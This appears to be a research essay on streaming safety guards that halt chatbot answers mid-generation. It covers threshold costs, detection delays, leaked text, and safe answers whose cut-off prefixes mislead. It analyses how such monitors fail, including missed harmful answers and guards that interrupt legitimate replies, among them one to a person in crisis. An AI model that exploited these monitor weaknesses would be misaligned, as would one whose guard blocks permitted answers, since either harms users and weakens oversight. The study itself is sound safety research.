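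Suppose a service produces one million answers, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its guard catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly stops 0.5% of benign ones.

| | Stopped | Not stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |

Only 16% of the 5,945 stops are right, because benign answers outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

The same correction applies to the delay-k sweep. With k = 10, precision is 0.98 on FineHarm, where 44% of the answers are harmful. If only 0.1% were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 0.06.

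For half of its stops to be correct, the service would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 0.095% without losing any recall. Raising the threshold would lower that rate but also let more harmful answers through. Whether that is worth it depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful answer than to interrupt a legitimate one.

### The cost of being wrong

Let P be the probability that the rest of the answer is harmful, given everything the guard has seen. C is the cost of interrupting a legitimate answer, and H is the harm that a stop averts if the rest is harmful. If the service stops, it pays C whenever the answer was legitimate, so the expected cost is (1 − P) · C. If it lets the answer run, the expected cost is P · H. Stopping is better when

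P · H > (1 − P) · C

which rearranges to

P > C/(C + H)

If the harm is as bad as an interruption, the service should stop an answer only when harm is more likely than not. If the harm is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The guard in the example above makes about 5.3 wrong stops for every right one, so its stops are worthwhile overall if the average harm averted is more than 5.3 times as bad as an interruption. Most people would accept far more wrong stops than that to prevent detailed help with a nerve agent, but they probably wouldn't accept even that many to prevent a rude joke.

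Using the same threshold for every subject makes sense only if missed harm and interrupted answers are about as serious in one subject as in another. If the guard also identifies the category of harm, a service could stop answers about weapons at a low probability of harm and stop insults only at a high one.

The rule requires a true probability, and a guard's score usually isn't one on live traffic. Suppose a score of 0.975 means a 97.5% chance of harm on a test set where half the answers are harmful. The odds of harm are then 39 to 1. On a service where only one answer in 1,000 is harmful, dividing those odds by 999 gives a probability of about 3.8%. By the same calculation, a score of 0.70 means a 0.23% chance of harm. This correction goes too far if everyday answers score lower than the test set's benign answers, as they probably do, because a high score is then stronger evidence of harm.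 Determining what a score means on a particular service requires data from that service.

StreamGuard's forecast comes closest to what the rule needs, but it estimates how harmful the complete answer will be. H should exclude harm from text the user has already read, because stopping the answer can't undo it.

H also shrinks as the answer goes on. Suppose the harm averted by stopping at the start is 99 times the loss from interrupting a legitimate answer, and the harm is spread evenly through the text. The threshold is then 1% at the start and about 9% when a tenth of the answer remains. Just before the last token, almost no harm is left to avert, so stopping is hardly ever worthwhile. A fixed threshold doesn't account for this, but a service can't simply raise the threshold over time, because the answer's length isn't known in advance and the most dangerous step may come last.

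C varies too, because losing a safety warning costs more than losing the last line of a recipe.

### What waiting adds and what it costs

The cost rule compares stopping now with never stopping. A service can also wait for more text before deciding, which gives the guard more evidence but shows the user more of a harmful answer.

Suppose an answer has a 20% probability of being harmful, interrupting a legitimate answer is a loss of 1, and the harm still to come in a harmful answer is a loss of 10. Under the cost rule, the service should stop the answer, since 20% is above 1/11, or about 9%. The expected loss is 0.8 if it stops and 2 if it lets the answer run. If another 20 tokens would show for certain whether the answer is harmful, and would contain 5% of the remaining harm, the expected loss from waiting is only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, because the service would then stop harmful answers and let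 legitimate ones finish. If those tokens contained half of the remaining harm, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.2 × 5 = 1, so stopping at once would be better. A real guard would still be uncertain after 20 tokens, so waiting would help less than in this example.

In the bleach answer, waiting would have paid off quickly. The score was 0.86 at "clean" and 0.49 two tokens later, at "but".

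The statistics of change detection set a minimum for how long a detector has to wait. With at least γ tokens between false alarms on average, the average delay after the onset is, for large γ, at least about

ln γ / D

where D measures how much evidence each token provides. Itkin estimates D at 3.5 for invented claims, which gives a minimum of 1.3 tokens when γ is 100. Making false alarms 100 times rarer only doubles it to 2.6. In theory, then, a detector can cut false alarms sharply and wait only slightly longer.

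Real detectors fall far short of this. Itkin's fastest one at that false-alarm level took an average of 11.5 tokens, counting only the 24% of onsets it caught. None of the detectors he lists at that level caught more than 40%. When he counted each miss as a delay until the end of the answer, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Rescaling the scores didn't help, because it doesn't change how well they separate true from false text. His numbers are for invented claims and may not apply to dangerous instructions, but a service that waits for a weak guard to reach certainty before stopping an answer faces the same problem.

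Itkin's fastest detector uses CUSUM, a rule that adds up evidence and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + evidence from token t)

The reset to zero helps CUSUM react quickly when an answer turns harmful late. Suppose each harmless token counts −1 and each suspicious one +2. After 100 harmless tokens, an ordinary running total would be −100, and it would take 50 suspicious tokens to get back to zero. CUSUM would still be at zero, so three suspicious tokens would bring it to 6. An attacker therefore can't delay detection by putting a long harmless introduction before the dangerous part.

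Harmful text can reach the user before a guard's score crosses the threshold. In an example from Wei and colleagues, their guard, ADTGuard, monitored a 236-token answer that offered ways to ridicule someone in euphemistic language. The score rose as the suggestions accumulated and first passed the threshold of 0.5 at token 105, after the user had received four suggestions. Stopping there withheld six more and a closing reassurance. In a benign discussion of 424 tokens, the same guard's score never rose above 0.0036, so a much lower threshold would not have interrupted that answer and might have stopped the harmful one sooner. However, the researchers chose both answers as illustrations, and a threshold that suits these two could interrupt many others.

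The time between checks also adds to the wait. Yu and colleagues check after each sentence, which gives the guard fewer chances to raise a false alarm but means harmful text can continue until the sentence ends. On a test set that includes the model's reasoning, the guard had flagged 89.75% of harmful answers after two sentences and 99.81% after six. If a service shows text as soon as the model produces it, those extra sentences are already on the screen. A buffer that holds text back would let the guard check them before they are shown.

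## When is the part already shown harmful in itself?

A stop can leave harmful text on the screen in two ways. If the full answer is harmful and the stop comes late, the user has already received some of the harmful text. If the full answer is safe, the stop can fall between a risky statement and the words that make it safe. A faster guard reduces the harm from late stops, but it can't help when a safe answer loses its warning, because the stop itself causes that harm.

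### Harmful answers stopped late

Lenin and colleagues list leaked text among the limitations of HaloGuard 2.0. The number of leaked tokens is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how much harm the text does.

Suppose a guard stops two answers after 20 tokens. Both are harmful from the start and would have run to 400 tokens. One tells a violent man where his former wife now lives: "She's at 14 Larch Road, flat 3, and usually gets home around six." The other is a twelve-step procedure for making a poison, and its first 20 tokens list glassware. Both users see 5% of the answer, but the would-be poisoner has only part of the list of supplies, while the man has the full address, so withholding the other 380 tokens from him achieves almost nothing.

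Let h(s) be the harm that the first s tokens make possible, and T the length of the full answer. Then

harm leaked = h(s)

harm prevented = h(T) − h(s)

For the address, h reaches its full value within about a dozen tokens. An insult can also do all its harm in one sentence. For the procedure, h may stay near zero until the last necessary step. But if the hard part is knowing which ingredient to use, the opening line may reveal it. A user can also make a second request for a version that starts at step four, then combine the fragments. A guard that scores each answer separately won't detect how much the user has collected.

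### Measuring what leaked

Most published measures record when the guard fired but not what the user had received by then. For example, Kavumba and colleagues would count a stop right after "around six" as on time, because their cut-off is the end of that sentence. Yu and colleagues report the average sentence, counted from the start of the answer, at which their guard first flags a harmful answer, so a high number could mean that the guard was slow or that the harm began late. The hand-marked onsets in *NExT-Guard* could be used to count the leaked tokens in each answer, but the paper compares only the overall distributions of stops and onsets. These can look alike even if many individual stops are far from their onsets.

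Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, come closer by counting the tokens between the onset and the first flag. Their guard, ToRA, reuses the weights of the model it monitors and adds a small number of its own. They compared it with the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model and with SingProbe, the Sing Team's guard, which reads the monitored model's internal states. They set each guard's threshold to flag at most 5% or 1% of 1,703 safe answers, then ran the guard on the Qwen Team's 813 unsafe ones.

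| Guard | Caught at 5% | Median delay at 5% | Caught at 1% | Median delay at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |

These delays are roughly 4 to 13 words long, enough for a phone number or a street address. Some of those words may be harmless, because the test data mark only the sentence where the harm begins. The median also doesn't reflect how much text leaks when a guard misses an answer. At the 1% setting, the three guards missed between 39% and 52% of the harmful answers, and each of those would have reached the user in full.

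Little of the delay comes from the guards' computing time. Kavumba and colleagues timed several guards at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than the language models paired with them took to produce a token. The guards let text through mostly because they have to process more of it before their scores are high enough to stop the answer.

*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct measure. It defines exposure as the number of harmful frames a viewer sees before the stop, so harmless frames after the first harmful one don't count. Without a guard, unsafe requests produced an average of 46.25 harmful frames out of 81. The average fell to 0.91 when a video model checked every chunk before release, and to 2.35 when, to save computation, a small guard picked the chunks for the video model to check.

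Exposure varied widely between streams. With the system that needs less compute, 81% of the streams from unsafe requests showed no harmful frames. Given the overall average, the other 19% must have shown about 12 each, or three quarters of a second of video. Exposure was highest for harm that lies in a sequence of actions, such as a crowd closing around someone, where each frame may look innocent on its own. The measure treats every harmful frame as equally bad.

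For private data, it makes more sense to count facts than tokens or frames. *PerceptFence* (2026), which deals with AI assistants that can see a user's screen, uses

exposure rate = sensitive items exposed / all sensitive items

An answer that reveals one of four phone numbers would score 25%, however long the answer is. But the test looks for exact matches, so a card number without its last digit counts as no exposure. The test also gives a password the same weight as a first name. The paper applies the measure to only 11 synthetic cases.

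For dangerous procedures, the nearest thing to a measure of severity comes from Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which compared the detail in attackers' answers with the detail an unguarded model gives. The pass mark was half that detail, so an attacker who got 40% would count as a failure, even if that 40% included the hardest step. A service could estimate h(s) by having graders score the exact text each user received, but none of these studies reports such a score for leaked text.

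### Safe answers with harmful beginnings

The bleach answer is safe in full but dangerous if it stops at "clean". Here are four more invented answers that are safe only when complete.

| Subject | Text the user receives | Text lost |
|---|---|---|
| A dose | Adults can take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every four hours | with a maximum of eight tablets in 24 hours. |
| A myth | Antibiotics cure colds and flu. | Many people believe this, but antibiotics act on bacteria, and viruses cause both illnesses. |
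| First aid | If someone has swallowed drain cleaner, rinse their mouth with water and call an ambulance. | Don't make them vomit, because the cleaner will burn their throat again. |
| A database command | DELETE FROM customers | WHERE last_order < '2015-01-01'; |

Someone who follows the shortened dosing instructions around the clock takes 12 tablets a day, 50% more than the maximum. The shortened myth means the opposite of the full answer. It also ends with a full stop, so the reader has no sign that anything is missing. A guard that checks only at the ends of sentences could still cut the answer there.

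The first-aid fragment is different because everything in it is correct, and most readers are better off with it than with nothing. It does harm only if a reader who would have followed the missing warning makes the person vomit. Deleting the fragment would protect readers from the shortened answers about the dose and the myth, but here it would remove the advice to call an ambulance.

The database command was meant to delete customers who haven't ordered since 2015. Without its last clause, it deletes every customer. A person might notice the mistake before running it, but a program that runs whatever it receives would delete the records. The danger depends on exactly where the text is cut. If it stopped one word earlier, at "DELETE FROM", the database would reject the command as incomplete.

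In the bleach answer, a cut anywhere from "ammonia" to the comma after "clean" leaves a dangerous fragment. Those are 6 of the 16 points where the answer could break off, so a random cut would leave a dangerous fragment 38% of the time. The guard does much worse if it stops at a single high score. With the invented scores from earlier, every threshold from 0.37 to 0.86 ends the answer at one of those points, because what makes the fragment dangerous also makes the score high.

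Any streamed answer of this kind is briefly misleading even if nothing stops it. At 40 tokens a second, "poisonous" appears about an eighth of a second after "clean", before anyone could act on the fragment, but if the answer is stopped between the two words, the text stays misleading.

The order of the sentences matters as much as their content. "Never take more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Within that limit, adults can take two every four hours" gives the same advice, but stopping it early can't leave the dose without its limit. How often safe answers have harmful beginnings therefore depends on where models place their warnings. The labels in FineHarm, HaloGuard's corpora and the Qwen Team's test set mark where harm begins but not where warnings begin, so they don't help measure this.

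### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Researchers in computer security studied a similar problem long before chatbots. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can only shut it down. The monitor doesn't know what the program would have done next. Writing P(σ) for "the run σ is acceptable", Schneider shows that an enforceable rule must meet three conditions:

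1. The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
2. If a beginning τ is unacceptable, so is every run that continues it: not P(τ) implies not P(τσ) for every continuation σ.
3. Every unacceptable run is already unacceptable after some finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. "Never send a message after reading a file" is one, because the violation happens at a definite moment and nothing the program does later can reverse it.

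A monitor can't enforce the rule "every customer who pays gets served" by stopping the program. A run that ends just after the payment breaks this rule, but the same run could have continued to the service and satisfied it. The monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else between payment and service, but it can't make the seller deliver. If it shuts the program down after the payment, the customer has paid and doesn't get served.

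Schneider writes about programs, so applying this to a chatbot's answers is an inference. The dosing answer that is cut short seems to have the same structure, with the dose in place of the payment and the maximum in place of the service. A guard that can only halt the answer cannot supply the maximum, and halting before the maximum is given causes the harm.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) requires a good monitor to be sound, so that everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent, so that it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeyed the rule. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that a monitor that can only halt a run generally can't be both when an unacceptable beginning can become an acceptable whole.

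In the bleach answer, for example, suppose the model has written "Some people mix bleach with" and the next token is "ammonia". If the monitor lets that token through and the answer ends there, the user has a dangerous fragment, so the monitor isn't sound. Halting before the token cuts off an answer that would have ended with a warning, so the monitor isn't transparent. More accurate scores for the prefix wouldn't solve this, because a safe answer and a harmful one can share a prefix.

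A monitor that only halts can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as "never name a dangerous mixture before warning about it". Schneider points out that a stricter rule can also forbid acceptable runs, and the strictest forbids all runs. For a chatbot, a stricter rule would mean fewer dangerous fragments but more interrupted answers.

Ligatti and colleagues allow one exception, which they expect to be rare in practice. Halting does no harm if every acceptable continuation would leave the meaning of the text already shown unchanged, as when only "Hope that helps!" could follow.

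### Holding text back until it is safe

Ligatti and colleagues describe edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert their own. They can therefore hold back a risky sequence while the program continues, and release it once the whole sequence is acceptable. In the bleach answer, such a monitor would withhold everything from "ammonia" onwards until the model had generated "poisonous gas", then show it all together. Without the warning, the user would not see the mixture.

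Ligatti and colleagues prove that holding text back can enforce any rule on runs that end, provided the monitor can tell whether a finite run obeys the rule and the rule permits an empty run. Every answer ends, so in theory this method solves the lost-warning problem. In practice, a buffer of fixed length catches only the warnings that arrive within it, and a real guard can't always tell whether the text is acceptable.

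However, some actions can't wait. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email that has to go out before the program can receive a reply. They also note that an action may have a different effect if it happens later, which matters for first-aid instructions. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In a streaming service, a monitor could prevent a token from reaching the user but could only observe one already on the screen.

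*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) applies the theory directly to chatbot text. It describes a monitor that checks each chunk of a model's output before release and blocks the chunk that completes a forbidden combination of two word patterns. Later text can still undo a match. For example, a pattern for the whole word "cat" matches text that ends in "cat", but no longer matches if the next letter makes it "cats". The monitor uses only the text so far, so it may block a chunk that one more letter would have made acceptable. In about 200,000 test cases, it always gave the same decision as a slower program that rescanned the full text each time. Frost says this shows that the monitor conforms to fixed patterns, not that it can recognise harmful meaning.

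Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, finds a similar limit for AI agents that send emails or move money. A gate that approves each action before it takes effect can't enforce "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". Nothing can retract a payment once it has gone through, and blocking it beforehand would also stop runs in which the confirmation would have followed. This result assumes that the gate judges every action correctly, so a gate that makes mistakes has this limit in addition to its own errors.

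### Do answers meet the condition?

Halting is enough if no later text can turn a harmful prefix into a safe answer or, equivalently, if every prefix of a safe answer is safe. The shortened dose is a counterexample, so this condition does not hold.

Some content is harmful whatever follows it. Adding "Please keep this to yourself" doesn't make a leaked address private again, and a disclaimer doesn't make a working poison recipe harmless. But in much medical and safety advice, in answers that state a myth before correcting it, and in code where a later clause limits an earlier one, whether the first part is harmful depends on the rest. Halting therefore suits private data and weapons instructions much better than it suits advice.

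Guards often treat all of these alike. *Kelp* (2025), which describes a guard that reads a model's internal states, explicitly assumes that later tokens should not turn the verdict back to safe after an unsafe prefix. The guard's training penalises any drop in the harm score. Lenin and colleagues likewise make their guard's verdict final once it flags an answer as harmful.

Training labels rest on the same assumption. Lenin and colleagues label every token of a safe answer as safe. Zibakhsh and colleagues apply the safe label at up to 128 sampled points in each such answer, and search for unsafe passages only in answers labelled unsafe overall. "Some people mix bleach with ammonia for a stronger clean" would be labelled safe at every token if a warning followed. That label makes sense as a signal for the guard to let the answer continue, but it misdescribes the fragment a user would be left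 with if the answer were stopped before the warning.

These labels can't be used to estimate how many safe answers have harmful beginnings, because they rest on the assumption that none do. The usual tests don't measure this either, since they count false alarms without checking whether the text already shown is harmful. To find out, researchers could cut safe answers where guards stop them and ask people to judge the fragments without seeing the rest. If one fragment in ten were harmful, the 7.41% false-alarm rate that Yu and colleagues report would mean about seven harmful fragments per 1,000 safe answers.

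### A reply to someone in distress

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they no longer want to be alive. The model begins, "I'm glad you told me. Are you thinking about killing yourself tonight?" The phrase "killing yourself" triggers the guard, which ends the stream before the model can give the number of a crisis line and offer to keep talking.

The harm comes from what is missing, since the two sentences on the screen contain no dangerous information. A person who has just disclosed something very serious gets a question and then silence, which they may take as a rejection, and they don't have the number. Withholding the whole reply would be no better.

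Even the more generous theory, from Ligatti and colleagues, doesn't cover this case, because it requires the empty run to be acceptable and here an empty reply is a failure. Schneider's paper gives the related example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. No monitor can enforce this rule by halting the program, because time continues to pass. "Give a person in crisis a way to reach help within 30 seconds" would be a rule of the same kind.

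*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, includes "No silent failure in crisis mode" among the rules that software can check while a system runs. The check needs only the record of events so far, so a service could use it to detect when a guard has cut off a reply and nothing has followed. To satisfy the rule, the service would also have to send something.

The interruption can also affect the rest of the conversation. If the developer follows Anthropic's rule about resetting or editing the conversation after a refusal, this may remove the person's disclosure, and the model may write its next reply without it.

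A higher threshold would make such interruptions rarer. Under the earlier rule for setting the threshold, if cutting off a supportive reply is three times as bad as the harm a correct stop would prevent, the service should stop only when harm is more than 75% likely. But a reply that describes a method of suicide to the same person could be fatal, so its threshold should be very low. The guard therefore has to distinguish a question about suicide from instructions for it.

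## How much of a legitimate answer's meaning survives a cut?

A fragment of a legitimate answer can mislead even if it contains nothing dangerous and every sentence in it is true. Some fragments only omit information, but others lead the reader to a different conclusion than the full answer would have.

### A comparison that stops halfway

Suppose someone asks which of two bicycle locks to buy for a bike that stands outside overnight. The model is on its way to an answer of ten statements:

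1. The Alder costs £40.
2. It weighs 900 grams.
3. It folds small enough to fit in a jacket pocket.
4. It has a two-year guarantee.
5. But a thief with bolt croppers can cut through it in seconds.
6. The Birch costs £65.
7. It weighs 1.6 kilograms.
8. Bolt croppers can't cut it.
9. It also has a two-year guarantee.
10. For a bike left outside overnight, buy the Birch.

The fifth sentence sounds like advice for thieves. A guard that checks each sentence before the user sees it flags this one, and the service ends the answer after the fourth.

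Four of the ten statements survive, and all four are accurate. But they contain only the case for the Alder, so the user would probably buy it, while the full answer recommends the Birch. Other cuts would have had other effects:

| What the user gets | Statements that survive | What the user would probably buy |
|---|---|---|
| Statements 1 to 4 | 4 of 10 | The Alder |
| Statements 1 to 5 | 5 of 10 | Unclear, but probably not the Alder |
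| Statements 1 to 9 | 9 of 10 | The Birch |
| Statement 10, then 1 to 3 | 4 of 10 | The Birch |

In the last row, the model puts its recommendation first, so the user buys the right lock without knowing why. That fragment is as short as the one in the first row, and counting the surviving statements doesn't distinguish them.

*Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) includes a real case in which a cut only removed content. Someone asked a model for five examples of how politicians exploit a statistical fallacy, and the answer stopped partway through the third. The two finished examples mean what they would have meant in the full answer, and the user can tell from the request that the rest are missing.

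Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a summary can leave out a condition or qualification needed to preserve the source's meaning, even when the source supports everything the summary says. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Peters and Chin-Yee in which AI summaries of scientific papers often left out details that limit the findings, which made the conclusions too general.

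### A stop controller that passed its tests

The closest measurements of what a cut removes come from research on making answers shorter, with no guard involved. Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Truncation*, built a controller that makes a model more likely to produce its end-of-answer token as the answer grows. The controller ends the answer when

g · w · ℓ > 1

Here ℓ rises from 0 to 1 with the answer's length, and g rises from 0 to 1 with the model's uncertainty about the next token. The weight w is fixed at 1.1, and no term measures what the answer is about. In practice, the controller ended an answer at the first sufficiently uncertain token after about token 380 or 400, depending on the model.

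The team proved that this always leaves a prefix of the original answer, provided the model picks the most probable token at every step. These cuts therefore differ from a guard's only in where they end the answer.

The test used 64 questions from MT-Bench and three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The controller removed 19.9% of the tokens from Mistral's answers, 32.6% from Qwen's and 34.2% from Llama's. To check that quality held up, the team used BERTScore, a measure of similarity between two texts. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, and each token is then paired with the most similar one in the other text:

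precision = average similarity of the shortened answer's tokens to their best matches

recall = average similarity of the comparison text's tokens to their best matches

The F-score combines precision and recall. Every token gets a best match, so missing text can still earn partial credit. If the lock answer stops after the fourth statement, the tokens in the missing sentence "The Birch costs £65" still closely match those in "The Alder costs £40", which is about a different lock.

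Before the test, the team set the largest acceptable fall in BERTScore at between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on the model. The controller stayed within this limit on all three models. But the answers it shortened lost 0.10 to 0.18 of recall on average, so the limit allowed a fall about as large as the actual loss. The average also looked better because 102 of the 192 test answers had ended before the controller acted. A service that averaged completed and interrupted answers together would likewise understate the damage to the interrupted ones.

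The team then examined every decision the controller made on 17 prompts. It shortened eight answers, seven of them mid-sentence. It removed 56 sentences, an average of seven per shortened answer, and all of them were new content. It removed none of the 12 redundant sentences in the answers.

BERTScore can also fail to penalize truncation. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) cut the ends off news summaries and compared what was left with other people's summaries of the same articles. As the cuts got deeper, precision rose enough to cancel out the fall in recall, so the F-score didn't drop. The researchers suspect this happened because different summaries of an article have more in common at the beginning than at the end. They recommend reporting precision and recall separately or giving recall more weight. The problem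 should be smaller when researchers compare a fragment with its own full answer, because precision is then already close to its maximum before the cut.

### Which statements survive

*Beyond Truncation* also uses a measure that comes closer to counting statements. It relies on an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one sentence follows from another. For each sentence in the full answer, the measure finds the sentence in the shortened answer that best supports it, then averages the results:

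coverage = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ P(kept sentence j entails original sentence i)

where n is the number of sentences in the full answer. Even a full answer compared with itself scores slightly below 1, because the entailment model makes mistakes. That score serves as the ceiling. The team measured coverage on 24 new prompts per model.

| Model | Tokens removed | Ceiling | Coverage after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
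| Mistral 7B | 25.0% | 0.958 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.3% | 0.988 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.3% | 0.989 | 0.753 |

Coverage fell by between 10% and 24% of its ceiling, slightly less than the share of tokens removed. These averages seem to include answers that the controller left whole, in which case the shortened answers lost more on average.

But coverage gives every sentence the same weight. A perfect entailment model would score both four-statement lock fragments at about 0.4, even though one of them sends the user to the wrong lock.

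The amount of content an answer retains is also a poor guide to its usefulness. *Say Less, Mean Better* compared two ways of shortening answers to 330 questions by nearly half. One cut the finished answer. The other asked the model for a complete answer in about 200 words and let it stop early only at the end of a sentence or a closed block of text. A separate language model graded the results.

| Answer | Original content kept | Score out of 10 | Judged complete |
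|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | All | 8.42 | 85% |
| Cut to the shorter length | 58% | 6.46 | 11% |
| Planned to be short | 37% | 8.04 | 77% |

The planned answers kept less of the original content than the cut ones, but were complete far more often. Broken sentences explain only part of the difference in completeness. When the team trimmed each cut answer back to its last full sentence, the grader still judged only 40% of them complete.

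The grader was much better at identifying answers that broke off than answers that lacked requested parts. On a sample of 96 answers, its agreement with the team had a kappa of 0.97 for breaking off, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.26 for missing parts, which the grader reported too often.

### Omissions that automatic checks approved

ELIDE, the second method in *Beyond Truncation*, is meant to remove only repetition. The model generates its whole answer, and ELIDE shows or withholds each sentence. It withholds a sentence if the sentence closely resembles earlier text and an entailment model gives at least a 50% probability that the text already shown implies it. The withheld sentence stays in the model's context, so the rest of the answer doesn't change.

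The first results, on the 24 new prompts, looked good. ELIDE removed 0.9% to 2.2% of the text, and coverage stayed within 0.007 of the ceiling. The team read all 40 omissions and found that 35 were repetitions, closing remarks or restatements of the question.

The team then ran ELIDE on 670 public prompts with all three models. The results again passed the automatic measures, but when the team read 936 of the omissions, they found that 59.4% had removed real content or damaged the answer's form. In a list of names, for example, ELIDE would show "It is a unisex name" once and withhold it after later names as a repetition. It also removed the chorus from songs, and it withheld "The chemical symbol for sodium is Na" as a repetition of the question, although that sentence was the answer.

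Raising the entailment threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 reduced the amount of text removed by three quarters, but about 60% of the remaining omissions were still harmful. The entailment model was most confident when identical sentences were about different things, because identical sentences do entail each other.

The team therefore changed ELIDE so that only text within the same list item can justify withholding a sentence from that item. Further rules protect very short sentences, verse, dialogue and direct answers to the question. The team read 363 omissions from two new sets of prompts and found that 37 of them, about 10%, were harmful. The upper end of the confidence interval was 13.7%, above the 10% maximum the team had set in advance for calling harm rare.

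ELIDE removes scattered sentences, while a guard removes the end of an answer, so these rates don't apply to safety stops. The failure of the automatic checks is more relevant, because a service might use similar checks to show that its interrupted answers keep their meaning. A second language model, used to check whether a reader could recover the withheld content, classified about nine in ten of the harmful omissions as recoverable.

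*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar weakness in automatic judges of AI-written clinical notes. Eight versions of a judge compared altered notes with intact ones. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at detecting added or changed facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 at detecting omitted ones, where 0.50 is chance. The best version reached 0.68 on omissions of critical facts. Karkehabadi and colleagues explain that omissions are hard to detect because they leave no text to inspect.

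### Why safety stops probably remove more

The stop controller waited until an answer was nearly 400 tokens long, but guards often act much sooner. On five test sets, Yu and colleagues' guard first classified answers as unsafe after an average of 5% to 27% of their tokens. Lenin and colleagues found that some false alarms come within the first three tokens.

If coverage keeps falling roughly in line with the number of tokens removed, a legitimate answer cut off after 5% to 27% of its length would lose about three quarters of its content or more. This estimate is an inference from two separate sets of results, and the timing figures come from unsafe decisions in general, not specifically from false alarms. An answer that makes its main point first would lose less of what matters.

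The coverage figures come from small models that always picked the most probable token, and larger models may organise their answers differently. The figures also rely on the team's own reading of the answers, without outside annotators.

A fragment is probably most misleading when the answer is cut somewhere in the middle, where it is long enough to support a decision but is missing the case against it. An answer cut after three tokens has lost more content, but it is so short that the user knows to look elsewhere. The lock answer becomes misleading only once it has made a convincing case for the Alder. Guards may increase the risk of a wrong conclusion, because the dangers that trigger them are often the drawbacks of a product or treatment.

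### What readers conclude from half the information

No published study appears to have measured how much of an answer's meaning survives a safety stop, or to have shown people answers cut off this way and asked what they concluded. The best available evidence comes from psychology experiments on one-sided information.

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people in the United States whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. One group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Each of the other groups read the neutral point and only one side's arguments, and nobody told them that anything was missing.

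Of those who read both sides, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only the arguments for it and about 23% of those who read only the arguments against. People who read half the arguments felt just as well informed as those who read all of them, and were more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, compared with 65).

Some participants then read the missing arguments. Most kept their original recommendation, but enough changed their minds to bring the share in favour of merging back to about the control group's level. Unlike these participants, someone who buys the wrong lock after reading part of an answer may never see the rest.

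These participants had no sign that their information was incomplete, whereas an answer that stops mid-sentence gives the reader a clue. An older study suggests that the clue may not be enough. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students summaries of legal disputes and asked how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. They repeatedly told students who saw only one side's arguments that the jurors had seen both. Students who read the plaintiff's arguments still predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read the defendant's predicted 9.5. Both groups were also more confident than those who had read both sides.

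In a later experiment, the bias shrank when students first rated how strong the unseen arguments were likely to be. The gap between the two sides' predictions was 2.7 votes with this question and 7.1 without it. Thinking about what the missing information might be therefore seems to help much more than just knowing that something is missing.

*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that shoppers, too, often form strong opinions of a product when important facts about it are missing, though experts are more likely to notice the gap. In the paper's first experiment, 39 students read four good points about a pen. Those in a neutral mood then gave an average rating of 5.1 out of 7 to four features the description hadn't mentioned. A buyer who reads that the Alder is light, cheap and compact may likewise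 assume that it is secure.

Language models that simulate readers may not make the same mistakes as people. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines answers that become shorter because a model has stored a user's preference for brevity. In one test, GPT-6 Luna acted as a non-expert and made a plan based on each answer. A second model judged 20% of the plans harmful after ordinary answers and between 20% and 23% under the other conditions. The simulated reader filled gaps from its own knowledge and became less confident after very short answers, while the people in the school experiment became more confident with less information. The paper leaves open how shorter answers affect human readers.

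Researchers could measure how much meaning survives a safety stop by adapting the school experiment. They would run a guard on legitimate answers, give one group of people the full text and another the fragment, and ask both groups what they would do. They would also need to compare stops in mid-sentence with stops at the end of a sentence, because the lock answer ends on a complete fourth statement and the user has no reason to suspect a fifth.

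## What can a service do besides leaving a fragment on the screen?

In a thread on Google's forum, *'finish_reason': 'SAFETY'*, a developer who used the company's models to write documents complained that the text would suddenly break off for safety reasons. The developer asked whether to try again or tell users why the text had stopped, and the reply left that choice to the application. A service can also delay showing the text, retract text it has already shown, or have the model write something else. Some of these measures reduce leaked text, and others help readers when the guard cuts short a legitimate answer.

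### A hold-back buffer

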